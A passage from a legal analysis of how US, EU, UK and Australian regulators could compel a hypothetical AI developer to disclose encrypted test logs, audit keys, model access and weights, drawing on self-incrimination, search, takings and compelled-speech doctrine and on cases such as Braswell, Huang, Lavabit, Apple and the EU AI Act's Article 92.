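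Because producing the records is the company's act, prosecutors cannot attribute it to the custodian at his own trial. They may not tell the jury that he received the subpoena or delivered the records. They may prove that the company produced them, and if he held a senior post, the jury may infer that he had them or knew what they contained. This protects an engineer at a large company fairly well, but it does less for the head of a tiny one, because the jury will guess who delivered the records. The Court left open whether the rule applies to a custodian who can show that the jury would inevitably conclude that he produced the records, for instance because he is the only officer and employee.

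Justice Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, argued that custodians in the earlier cases had objected to what their documents contained, and that none had claimed the delivery itself would incriminate them. Delivery is the custodian's own act, because he has to use his own knowledge to find and identify the documents. The subpoena had named Braswell, and the government told the Court that it often names an individual so that it can make that person comply. Kennedy also asked why the jury should not hear that Braswell had delivered the records if the Fifth Amendment did not protect him. He would have given the custodian immunity for the act of delivery and let prosecutors use the records freely.

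Kennedy is more convincing about who is testifying, and the majority's limit on evidence is hard to explain unless the custodian had a right that needed protecting. But the majority's practical worry is real when one person controls the only way to reach the records. This used to happen mainly in very small firms, and encryption can make it happen in a large one.

Lower courts have since refused to narrow the rule. In 2018 the owner of several small companies argued before the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, that *Braswell* was no longer valid after *Citizens United* and *Hobby Lobby*, in which the Supreme Court recognised companies' rights to political speech and religious exercise. The court disagreed and applied the rule even to companies that were essentially run by one person. In 2020 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied it to trusts. Academic critics still argue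 that the rule conflicts with the rest of Fifth Amendment law, but only the Supreme Court can overrule *Braswell*.

A company also cannot avoid the rule by naming someone else as custodian. In *In Re Sealed Case*, a chief executive argued that he was not a custodian because the company had given that title to another employee. The D.C. Circuit ordered him to produce the records anyway. Larkfield likewise could not protect its chief engineer by naming a junior colleague custodian of the keys.

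### Passcodes that only the employees knew

In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a custodian must produce the organization's records he has but cannot, without immunity, be made to "condemn himself by his own oral testimony". The case involved a union official who told a grand jury that he did not have the union's books and refused to say where they were. It therefore matters whether disclosing a passcode is more like producing a record or giving testimony.

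Kearney (2015), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Huang et al*, treated an employee's passcode as personal to the employee. Kearney, a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania, was hearing a civil case in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, accused former data analysts at the bank Capital One of insider trading. The bank had given the analysts smartphones and let them set their own passcodes. It owned the phones and any company documents on them, but for security it asked employees not to keep records of their passcodes. When the analysts left, they returned the phones to the bank, which gave them to the SEC. The SEC could not open the phones and demanded that each analyst "identify the Passcode".

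Kearney agreed with the SEC that the analysts could not have withheld the bank's documents. But the SEC had asked for their phone passcodes, which existed only in their minds. The bank had neither assigned the passcodes nor kept track of them, so they were not company records and the analysts could refuse to disclose them. The SEC also argued that the foregone conclusion rule applied because each analyst was the only user of his or her phone. Kearney rejected this argument because he followed the Eleventh Circuit in requiring evidence of what was on the phones. A judge who followed Kerr's test, as Rakoff later did in New York, might have decided this point for the SEC, since the only user of a phone presumably knows its passcode.

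The ruling does not bind other judges. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A revised approach to the Fifth Amendment and obtaining passcodes* doubts the outcome and argues that, even if it was correct, the judge reached it for the wrong reason. *Curcio*, which Kearney did not cite, would have been a firmer basis, because stating a passcode in reply to a written question is much more like telling a grand jury where the books are than like delivering them.

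That basis would also let a regulator ask for an order making a current employee unlock the company's records without disclosing the passcode. The regulator could argue that the unlocking was the company's act, because the majority in *Braswell* read *Curcio* as separating oral testimony from other incriminating acts. But Kennedy read *Curcio* as protecting whatever a person has to disclose from her own mind, by words or actions, which would probably cover typing a passcode too.

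*Huang* also left open whether people who have left a company are still its custodians. As Kearney notes, the Second Circuit has refused to apply *Braswell* to former employees, while the Eleventh Circuit treats them like current ones. The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Pennsylvania, has said that *Braswell* does not cover a former employee who produces documents he took from the company. A regulator that expects to need an engineer's help should therefore ask for it while she still works there.

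### A vault, a hardware device and one engineer's memory

Larkfield might keep its audit key in any of three places. The first is the company's vault, an encrypted store for passwords and keys. A key stored there is a company record on any sensible reading, because Larkfield keeps it for its business and the vault's administrator holds it as Larkfield's representative. Under *Braswell*, she would have to produce it even if doing so helped to show that she could have altered the logs. She might have a privilege not to disclose her own vault password, but another administrator could usually open the vault.

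If the key is inside a small hardware device, the employee who carries the device is holding company property. The Supreme Court's cases refer to books, records and documents, but their reasoning about representatives applies equally to an object that the company owns, so she would probably have to hand it over. Many such devices use a key without revealing it, so the regulator could decrypt the logs but would not get a copy of the key. If the device also needed a PIN that only she knew, the dispute would be the same as in *Huang*.

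A passphrase that exists only in one engineer's memory is the hardest for prosecutors to obtain. They could argue that she created it for her job and therefore holds it on Larkfield's behalf, but the government lost a similar argument in *Curcio* about what the official knew of the missing books. Prosecutors would have a better chance with an order that only required her to decrypt the logs at her desk, as she does every week.

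The engineer's privilege would not protect Larkfield. A company that receives a subpoena must find some way to comply, perhaps with a recovery key or an unencrypted backup. Larkfield could also tell the engineer to decrypt the logs and fire her if she refused, because the Fifth Amendment restrains the government and not private employers. But if prosecutors had pressed Larkfield to threaten her, she could argue that the threat came from the government.

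If nobody else can open the logs, Larkfield may be unable to comply, and a court would find it hard to punish the company for that. A rule requiring developers to stay able to read their own logs, like the one Apple's case suggests, would prevent this. Regulators would also seldom have to threaten an engineer.

### xAI's suit against a former engineer

A dispute between an AI company and one of its engineers has already raised some of these questions, although the demand came from a private company. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li for allegedly stealing trade secrets. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that Li allegedly uploaded company data to personal storage three days before he resigned. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, xAI also alleged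 that Li confessed and let the company search his devices, but that a week earlier he had changed the password to an account holding some of the secrets.

Judge Rita Lin signed a temporary order against Li on 2 September. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave him three business days to hand over control of his personal devices and online accounts for up to two weeks. He had to list everywhere he had stored xAI's confidential information and supply the passwords, keys and multi-factor authentication information needed to open his devices and accounts. If he claimed to have forgotten a password, he had to help xAI reset it. The order covered only devices and accounts he had created or used since joining xAI.

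On paper, the order's demands go well beyond what the SEC wanted in *Huang*. But the order also let Li refuse any of them on Fifth Amendment grounds if he identified which ones by the next day. The two sides would then argue over whether he had to comply anyway. So the order is weak authority for forcing an engineer to reveal passwords.

Li had good reason to object. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* reports that the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, seized phones and computers, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. His lawyer conceded that the judge would issue an order but warned that parts of it could raise self-incrimination problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

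Li then refused to answer many of xAI's questions and requests for documents, especially those about which devices, accounts or people might have received xAI's data. On 9 September Judge Lin ordered him to respond and to answer questions under oath, but let him claim the privilege question by question. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties. The law firm Beck Reed Riden does not mention any ruling that forced him to give up his passwords.

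The collective entity rule was of little use to xAI because Li had left the company and the devices were his own. The files on them may have belonged to xAI, but courts disagree about whether a former employee holds such files as a custodian.

Refusing still had consequences for Li. In a civil case, unlike a criminal one, the court may hold a person's silence against him. The temporary order also kept him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. A regulator with civil powers to fine people or bar them from certain work could put similar pressure on an engineer who refused to talk.

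Silence can also make it harder to investigate a company. Beck Reed Riden predicted that if important witnesses refused to answer, xAI would need forensic evidence and third-party records to connect OpenAI with the alleged theft. In June 2026, Judge Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

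### Immunity for the compelled act

Unlike xAI, the government can give the witness the kind of immunity that Hubbell had and then compel her to speak. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that this limited immunity is enough, so the government does not have to promise never to prosecute her.

The U.S. Supreme Court warned in *Braswell* that prosecutors who grant a witness immunity and later charge her may lose even evidence that they obtained properly, because they cannot meet the "heavy burden" of proving where it came from. Prosecutors who plan to use immunity to make a Larkfield engineer decrypt her laptop should therefore first make a dated record of all the evidence they already have about her.

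Judges cannot create this immunity on their own. Under the federal statute, prosecutors ask a court for an order, and certain agencies can issue one with the Attorney General's approval. The statute covers executive departments, such as the Commerce Department, and a list of named agencies. Congress would have to add a new independent AI regulator to that list for the statute to cover it.

The immunity also does not bind foreign prosecutors. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that a witness cannot claim the privilege because she fears prosecution abroad. A Larkfield engineer who feared prosecution only in Britain or France therefore could not refuse to answer an American regulator, and American immunity would not protect her in either country.

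The regulator can often avoid the self-incrimination problem by asking someone else. If two engineers can decrypt the logs and only one is a suspect, the other can decrypt them without incriminating herself.

### Records that the law requires people to keep

The required records rule removes the privilege against self-incrimination without giving anything in return. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a wartime price-control law required a fruit wholesaler to keep sales records. When officials demanded them, he objected that the records would incriminate him. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that he had no privilege over records that the law validly required him to keep for inspection.

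*Grosso v. United States* (1968) set three conditions for the required-records rule: the government's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the regulated person customarily keeps, and they must have "public aspects" that make them at least similar to public documents. Grosso had failed to pay a tax on betting. The Court found that the rule did not apply to him because the tax fell mainly on people the law already treated as criminals, so it was not neutral regulation.

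A duty on all developers to keep safety-test logs would probably meet these conditions. Its purpose would be to regulate a lawful business, and developers keep such logs anyway. The third condition, that the records have "public aspects", is vaguer, but logs that exist partly so that a public body can inspect them arguably meet it.

The rule does not fit keys well. A company may customarily keep some of its keys in a vault, but a memorised passphrase is not a record, and Capital One asked its employees not to record theirs. A key is also useful only while it stays secret, so it is odd to say that it has public aspects.

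A better statute would require developers to keep logs that they can produce as readable text on demand. An engineer who refused to decrypt the logs would then be withholding the required record itself. In a 2011 case about foreign bank account records, the Ninth Circuit held that the required records rule defeats a privilege claim based on the act of production. A court might extend that reasoning to decrypting a log, though making a person recall a passphrase is a larger step than making her fetch a bank statement.

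Since American companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege, the required records rule matters most for individuals. If a programmer released a powerful model under her own name, without forming a company, the collective entity rule would not apply to her, but a record-keeping duty could.

### Companies in Australia, the European Union and Britain

Australia's position is close to the American one. In *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex* (1993), an environmental regulator had charged an oil company with polluting the sea and demanded company documents to use as evidence. The High Court held, by four votes to three, that companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. The case is a useful precedent for AI because demanding a developer's test logs is much the same kind of request. An Australian regulator could demand them even after deciding to prosecute Larkfield, unless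 its statute said otherwise.

European Union law gives companies narrow protection against self-incrimination. *Orkem v Commission* (1989) arose when the European Commission questioned a French chemical company about a suspected cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even if doing so helps prove that it broke the law. But the Commission may not make it give answers that amount to admitting the infringement, because proving the infringement is the Commission's job. In *Commission v SGL Carbon* (2006), the Court confirmed that companies must produce existing documents.

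If a similar rule applied to AI, the Commission could ask Larkfield which tests it had run on the internal model, when, and with what results, but not whether it had misled the public about them. *Orkem* would hardly ever justify refusing to supply a key, because decrypting a log is not an admission of infringement. Individuals have more protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), which concerned a man suspected of insider dealing in Italy, the Court held that a person may refuse to answer a regulator's questions if the answers could expose them to a criminal penalty, or to an administrative one severe enough to count as criminal.

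British companies do have the privilege. The Court of Appeal recognised it in *Triplex Safety Glass v Lancegaye* (1939), and the House of Lords, then the highest court, later accepted that companies could invoke it. But Parliament can take it away, and courts sometimes conclude that a statute has done so implicitly. In a case from 2000, Hertfordshire County Council asked a waste company for information about clinical waste that officials had found on its sites. The company wanted an assurance that the council would not use its answers to prosecute it, but the Lords held that it had to answer without one. They reasoned that the council needed the information urgently to protect public health, that the questions were factual, and that a trial judge could exclude the answers if using them would be unfair.

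The privilege would therefore give Larkfield little protection in Britain if a statute gave an AI regulator clear powers to demand information. Under *R v S and A*, it would give even less protection against a section 49 notice. Parliament would still be wise to state whether the privilege applies and how prosecutors may use the answers. After *Saunders*, Parliament amended a range of investigation statutes so that prosecutors generally cannot use compelled answers as evidence against the person who gave them.

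Parliament can also remove an individual employee's privilege, as long as the result is compatible with her right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. Congress has less freedom. It could make Larkfield open its logs without offering anything in return, but it could override an engineer's valid Fifth Amendment claim only by giving her immunity.

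## US limits on demands for company secrets: search, speech and property

Under the collective entity rule, Larkfield has no privilege against self-incrimination in the United States, but it has other constitutional rights. It could argue that a demand is an unreasonable search, which the Fourth Amendment forbids; that the demand takes property without payment, which a separate clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids; or that the demand forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. These arguments mostly limit how a regulator may ask, how much it may see and what it may do with the material afterwards, and none of them gives a company a general right to keep its systems closed.

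### Subpoenas and inspections

The Fourth Amendment gives companies the least protection against subpoenas for records. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), a newspaper publisher refused to let a federal official check its books for violations of wage and hour law. The Supreme Court ruled that the official could examine them without grounds to suspect a violation. Oxford University Press summarises the ruling as holding that federal investigations of businesses are not generally the kind of search the amendment governs.

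In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order requiring salt companies to write new special reports showing how they were complying with a court decree. The Court set a light test, requiring that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand not be too indefinite, and the information be reasonably relevant. A company's main protection is that it can argue these points to a judge before it hands anything over.

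Inspections are harder to justify because officials enter private premises and choose what to look at. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed one. He could get it without evidence of a violation, by showing that the business had come up for inspection under a neutral plan.

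Closely regulated industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless inspection of a yard that dismantled cars. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Invalidates Los Angeles Law Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* (2015) lists three conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. In practice, the statute has to give owners notice of what inspectors may examine and limit when and where they may examine it.

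In *Los Angeles v. Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) refused to extend the exception to hotels. A city ordinance let police inspect guest registers on demand and arrest hotel owners who refused. The Court held 5–4 that owners must have a chance to have a neutral decision maker review the demand before they comply. An administrative subpoena would provide that chance, according to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*. An officer who reasonably suspected that the owner would tamper with the register could seize it while the review took place.

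### Whether access to a live model is a subpoena or an inspection

Demand 3 fits the subpoena cases well if the regulator asks for readable logs, because the logs are existing business records and bear directly on Larkfield's public claim about its safety tests. A demand for the audit key itself is easier to challenge, because the key would also give access to unrelated tests.

Demand 1 hardly raises a Fourth Amendment question. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that an undercover officer did not conduct a search by buying magazines in a shop, and a regulator could likewise buy an account on the deployed model.

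Demand 2 is the difficult one. If the regulator sent Larkfield fifty questions for the internal model, the company could run them and deliver the results, much as the salt companies wrote their reports. An employee's standing access is closer to an inspector walking through a factory, because inspectors would decide each day what to examine and Larkfield would have no specific request to challenge beforehand.

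Lower courts have ruled on continuing electronic access in other industries. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required home-rental platforms such as Airbnb to hand over host data every month. He distinguished this wholesale, recurring demand from a subpoena tied to a particular inquiry. In 2016, however, the Seventh Circuit relied on the exception for closely regulated industries to uphold a rule that trucks carry devices that automatically record drivers' hours and approximate locations.

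A regulator that wanted continuous access would therefore benefit if AI fell within that exception. The Supreme Court has placed only four industries within it: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. In *Patel*, the Court reasoned that running a hotel does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public, and that most rules for hotels also apply to many other businesses. In the risk it poses to the public, a developer of powerful AI models looks more like a mine than a hotel.

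The AI industry's newness does not necessarily rule out the exception either. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Supreme Court observed that it would be absurd if new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never qualify. But the exception also requires detailed regulation that puts owners on notice of inspections. No American statute yet regulates AI developers as closely as federal law regulates gun dealers, so a court would probably not apply the exception to them today. The argument for applying it would be stronger if Congress created a licensing system for the most capable models.

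Even then, the regulator would have to show why it could not let a judge review its plans first. Its best answer would be that Larkfield might change the model or its instructions while the two sides argued. An order to preserve the current versions would largely remove that danger, as seizing the hotel register would in *Patel*. An administrative warrant that names the models, the systems and the period of access would be safer, and it could authorise most of demand 2 without anyone having to decide whether AI is closely regulated.

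Demand 4 would be hard to defend under any of these tests. Larkfield's customers may have Fourth Amendment rights in the conversations that the master credential opens. Directing the demand to the cloud company instead would not avoid the problem. Lu argues that a cloud company may count as a government agent if it examines a customer's data only because the state requires it, and that encryption strengthens the customer's expectation of privacy. By her account, figures on how much computing power Larkfield uses would have less protection than its encrypted files.

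The weights in demand 5 are existing data, so a subpoena could in principle reach them. Larkfield would argue that the weights are not reasonably relevant to whether it reported its tests truthfully. If the regulator needed to repeat a test, a judge could let the regulator run it on Larkfield's servers.

### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI developers depend on trade secrecy because copyright requires a human author, while a model's weights are produced by a mathematical process, and because much of what makes a model good is know-how that is hard to patent. Publication destroys a trade secret but not a patent or copyright.

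*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case. Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data about its pesticides to get permission to sell them. The EPA wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and to publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended on what protection the law gave the data when the company submitted it.

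From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets. Monsanto had reasonably relied on that guarantee, so using or publishing data it submitted in those years could be a taking. The EPA owed Monsanto nothing for data submitted before 1972, because earlier law gave no such guarantee. It also owed nothing for data submitted after 1978, because the statute by then specified how the EPA could use and disclose companies' data, and Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products.

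This suggests that an AI statute should specify, before developers submit anything, who may see the material and whether officials may publish it. Musser warns that such terms may not be enough. Some scholars argue that the government cannot make companies give up property rights as a condition of a licence. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the growers' crop. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about safety information on hazardous products. Larkfield's test logs fit that description well, but a training technique that only saves money does not.

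When a regulation leaves property with some economic value, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the owner's loss, its reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. Musser found only one case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. Two of the three First Circuit judges voted against it, for different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroys all its value, while the other relied on *Penn Central*.

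None of the five demands requires publication, and a trade secret can keep its legal protection after confidential disclosure to a regulator. Larkfield would have a much stronger takings claim if officials published its methods, passed its weights to a rival or used them to build their own model. If a thief stole the regulator's copy, the loss could be just as great, but courts tend to treat such a loss as possible negligence, not as a taking. Supervised access avoids this problem because the regulator never holds a copy.

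Having inspectors work in Larkfield's offices raises a separate property question. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it added that the government can generally require access for health and safety inspections in return for a permit or similar benefit. Demand 2 would be easier to defend if it were a condition of a licence to operate and stayed within the licence's purposes.

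The Takings Clause requires compensation, so a regulator can sometimes demand a company's secrets if it pays for them. Musser recommends a procedure like the one in *Monsanto*, where companies had to take disputes over the value of their data to arbitration before suing the government. The First Circuit struck down the entire Massachusetts law, in part because it gave tobacco companies no way to claim compensation.

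### The xAI challenge in California

California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as its sources, size and copyright status. The AI developer xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law amounted to a taking of its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague.

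On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he accepted that dataset details could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But xAI had described the industry in general terms and not its own secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI never alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published their own summaries. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, suggests that this makes it harder to argue that the law forces developers to reveal anything valuable.

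xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. The law remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

The ruling would not help a regulator much with demand 5. Larkfield could identify its secret exactly, because the weights are a specific set of files that it guards closely and that a competitor could run at once. The ruling is more useful for demand 3, where Larkfield would have to explain which parts of the logs were secret and why, instead of labeling every test result a trade secret.

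The timing of a disclosure law could also matter. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, considers this retroactive coverage the weaker part of the state's case, since a company cannot go back and decide not to release a model. But he also argues that no developer could reasonably have expected such a new industry to stay unregulated. Both arguments would apply if a new statute demanded Larkfield's old test logs.

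### When disclosure becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the state may generally require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it.

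xAI wants strict scrutiny for AB 2013. Judge Bernal chose an intermediate test, because he thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech that helps customers compare products. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but no likelihood. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief to the Ninth Circuit, which argues for a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's broader arguments could also threaten other AI transparency laws and ordinary financial, environmental and safety disclosures.

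Companies have a stronger objection when they must give an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Lu similarly distinguishes objective figures, such as the computing power used to train an AI model, from subjective assessments of the model. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports a November 2026 ruling that is at least consistent with this distinction. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

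The five demands mostly avoid this problem because they seek existing records or access to a system. Agencies and courts routinely order companies to produce records, and producing a log does not make Larkfield endorse its contents. A regulator would run more risk by ordering Larkfield to publish an essay on how dangerous its internal model was. It could instead ask for the test scores and write the assessment itself.

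Larkfield might argue instead that its source code or weights are speech. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel held that the First Amendment protected the source code of cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never produced a ruling. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It reads the *Bernstein* opinion as excluding object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. The panel left object code undecided, so the opinion supports the paper's claim about weights only indirectly.

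The argument for protecting weights as speech is that developers make many choices about what a model learns, and that researchers share and study weights. In 2001 the Second Circuit held that computer code can be speech even though it also makes a machine do something, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what the code does than what it expresses. The argument against protection is that nobody at Larkfield wrote the individual numbers or could read a message in them. This second argument seems stronger, though no court has settled the question.

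The answer would matter a great deal for a law that banned Larkfield from publishing its weights. It matters much less for demand 5, because giving a regulator a confidential copy neither stops the company from speaking nor dictates what it says.

### Lavabit's encryption keys

Demand 4 has a close American precedent. In June 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, a small Texas email company, to help the FBI record addressing data, such as who was writing to whom, for one user's account. The user was almost certainly Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency. Lavabit's encryption prevented the FBI's equipment from reading the data. The government then obtained orders for the private keys that protected the traffic of all of Lavabit's about 400,000 users.

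Ladar Levison, who owned Lavabit, objected that the keys would expose all of Lavabit's users. He offered to collect the one user's data himself for $3,500, but prosecutors refused, partly because they wanted the data in real time. The judge accepted their assurance that the FBI's equipment would filter out other people's traffic. When the judge ordered Levison to surrender the keys, he delivered them as eleven printed pages in type too small to read. The judge held him and Lavabit in contempt and fined them $5,000 a day until they supplied a usable electronic copy. Levison did so two days later and then closed the service.

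In April 2014 the Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt ruling, mainly because Levison had not properly raised his legal arguments before the trial judge. The court did not decide whether the surveillance statutes let the government demand a company's private keys, or whether the Fourth Amendment allows the government to demand keys to everyone's traffic in order to watch one person.

*Lavabit* therefore shows that a court may use daily fines to extract a master credential, but not that a demand for one is lawful when a company contests it properly. Larkfield should raise its objections at the first hearing and make a workable offer early, such as supervised use of the credential. For demand 3, it should keep the audit key separate from any key that protects customers, so that it could surrender the audit key, if it had to, without exposing customers. The case has little bearing on demands 1,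 2 and 5.

### Apple's unlocking software

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software for the FBI. Agents had recovered the work phone of one of the attackers who killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, but the phone would become unreadable after ten wrong passcodes. The order required Apple to disable that feature, let agents submit guesses electronically and remove any added delay between them. The government said Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards.

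The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers dialled from particular lines. Apple replied that the telephone company already collected such data in the course of its business, but Apple would have to create something new that could endanger its other customers. It also argued that forcing it to write code would be compelled speech.

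No court resolved these arguments on appeal. The FBI opened the phone with a third party's help, and the government withdrew its case. In a drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had meanwhile refused to order Apple to help unlock a phone, holding that the Act did not authorize such an order. The government appealed but dropped the appeal when someone supplied the passcode.

Demands 1 and 3 require much less of Larkfield than the FBI wanted from Apple, as does demand 2 if Larkfield can meet it with existing tools. Demands 4 and 5 are for things that already exist, so the objection to them is that Larkfield would have to disclose too much, not that it would have to create something new. Larkfield's position would be closest to Apple's if a regulator ordered it to build a new audit interface, and the regulator would be unwise to base that order on the All Writs Act of 1789.

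A specific Act of Congress would answer the objection that judges were inventing the power, but not the objection about compelled speech. Lu agrees with Apple that a duty to write decryption tools probably compels speech, because code is expressive and the tools may contradict what a company has promised its customers. But software that runs only on an inspector's computer expresses little. Federal law has also required telephone companies since 1994 to design their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps. An audit interface that left customers' data untouched would contradict fewer promises than a wiretap does.

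### Trading firms' source code

In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed getting routine access to the source code of certain firms that trade by algorithm. The firms would have had to keep a repository of their code and, as with their other business records, open it to the CFTC and the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena. The firms replied that their code contained their trading strategies, and that a leak or theft from the government could ruin them.

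In 2016 the CFTC softened its proposal, suggesting that its staff use either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners would have to approve. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo voted against the revised plan, arguing that it still deprived firms of the protection of the subpoena process. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal and instead put forward general principles for managing the risks of electronic trading.

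The plan failed politically, and no judge ruled on whether it was constitutional. The firms already had to keep records and show them to inspectors, but they fought hard once the records included the source of their profits. AI developers would probably resist demand 5 at least as strongly. They would have less reason to fight a subpoena for test logs that inspectors read at the company's offices, because they could challenge it in court before complying and the government would keep no copy.

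## What AI laws and bills already let authorities demand

The European Union already has a broader power over AI developers than the CFTC sought over trading firms. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In the United States, a bill before Congress would give comparable access to outside auditors but not to officials. Most other arrangements only let authorities see reports, or depend on the developer's consent.

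### How the EU power works

The Commission would normally start by using Article 91 of the Act to request the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk (by default, those trained with more than 10^25 calculations), the documents include the results of the developer's own evaluations. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

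The next provision, *Article 92* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers access to the model itself. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information from Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, but it does not need a judge's approval or suspicion of a crime.

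Article 92 describes the access only briefly, as "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, gives the details. A decision demanding access must specify the technical means, tools and components the developer has to provide, as well as the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum standards for the connection, such as how fast the model responds and how many queries it can handle, so Larkfield could not comply by offering an account too slow for a proper test.

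The access can extend to source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. It can include every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission's demand must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer must remove any constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. If evaluators needed to know what a model could do without its safety filters, Larkfield would probably have to provide a version without them.

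The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record how evaluators use the model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This stops the developer from learning what the evaluators are looking for. But if someone stole or misused the evaluators' account, the developer would have no record of what was done with it.

Larkfield might argue that the implementing regulation goes further than the Act allows. Under EU law, implementing rules can fill in an act's details but cannot add to it, and Article 92 mentions neither weights nor hosting infrastructure. The Commission could answer that the Act gives it access to the model, and that the weights make up most of the model. That answer seems right if evaluators only want to examine the weights on Larkfield's servers. It is less convincing if they want to take a copy, because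 the regulation mentions access to weights but not handing them over.

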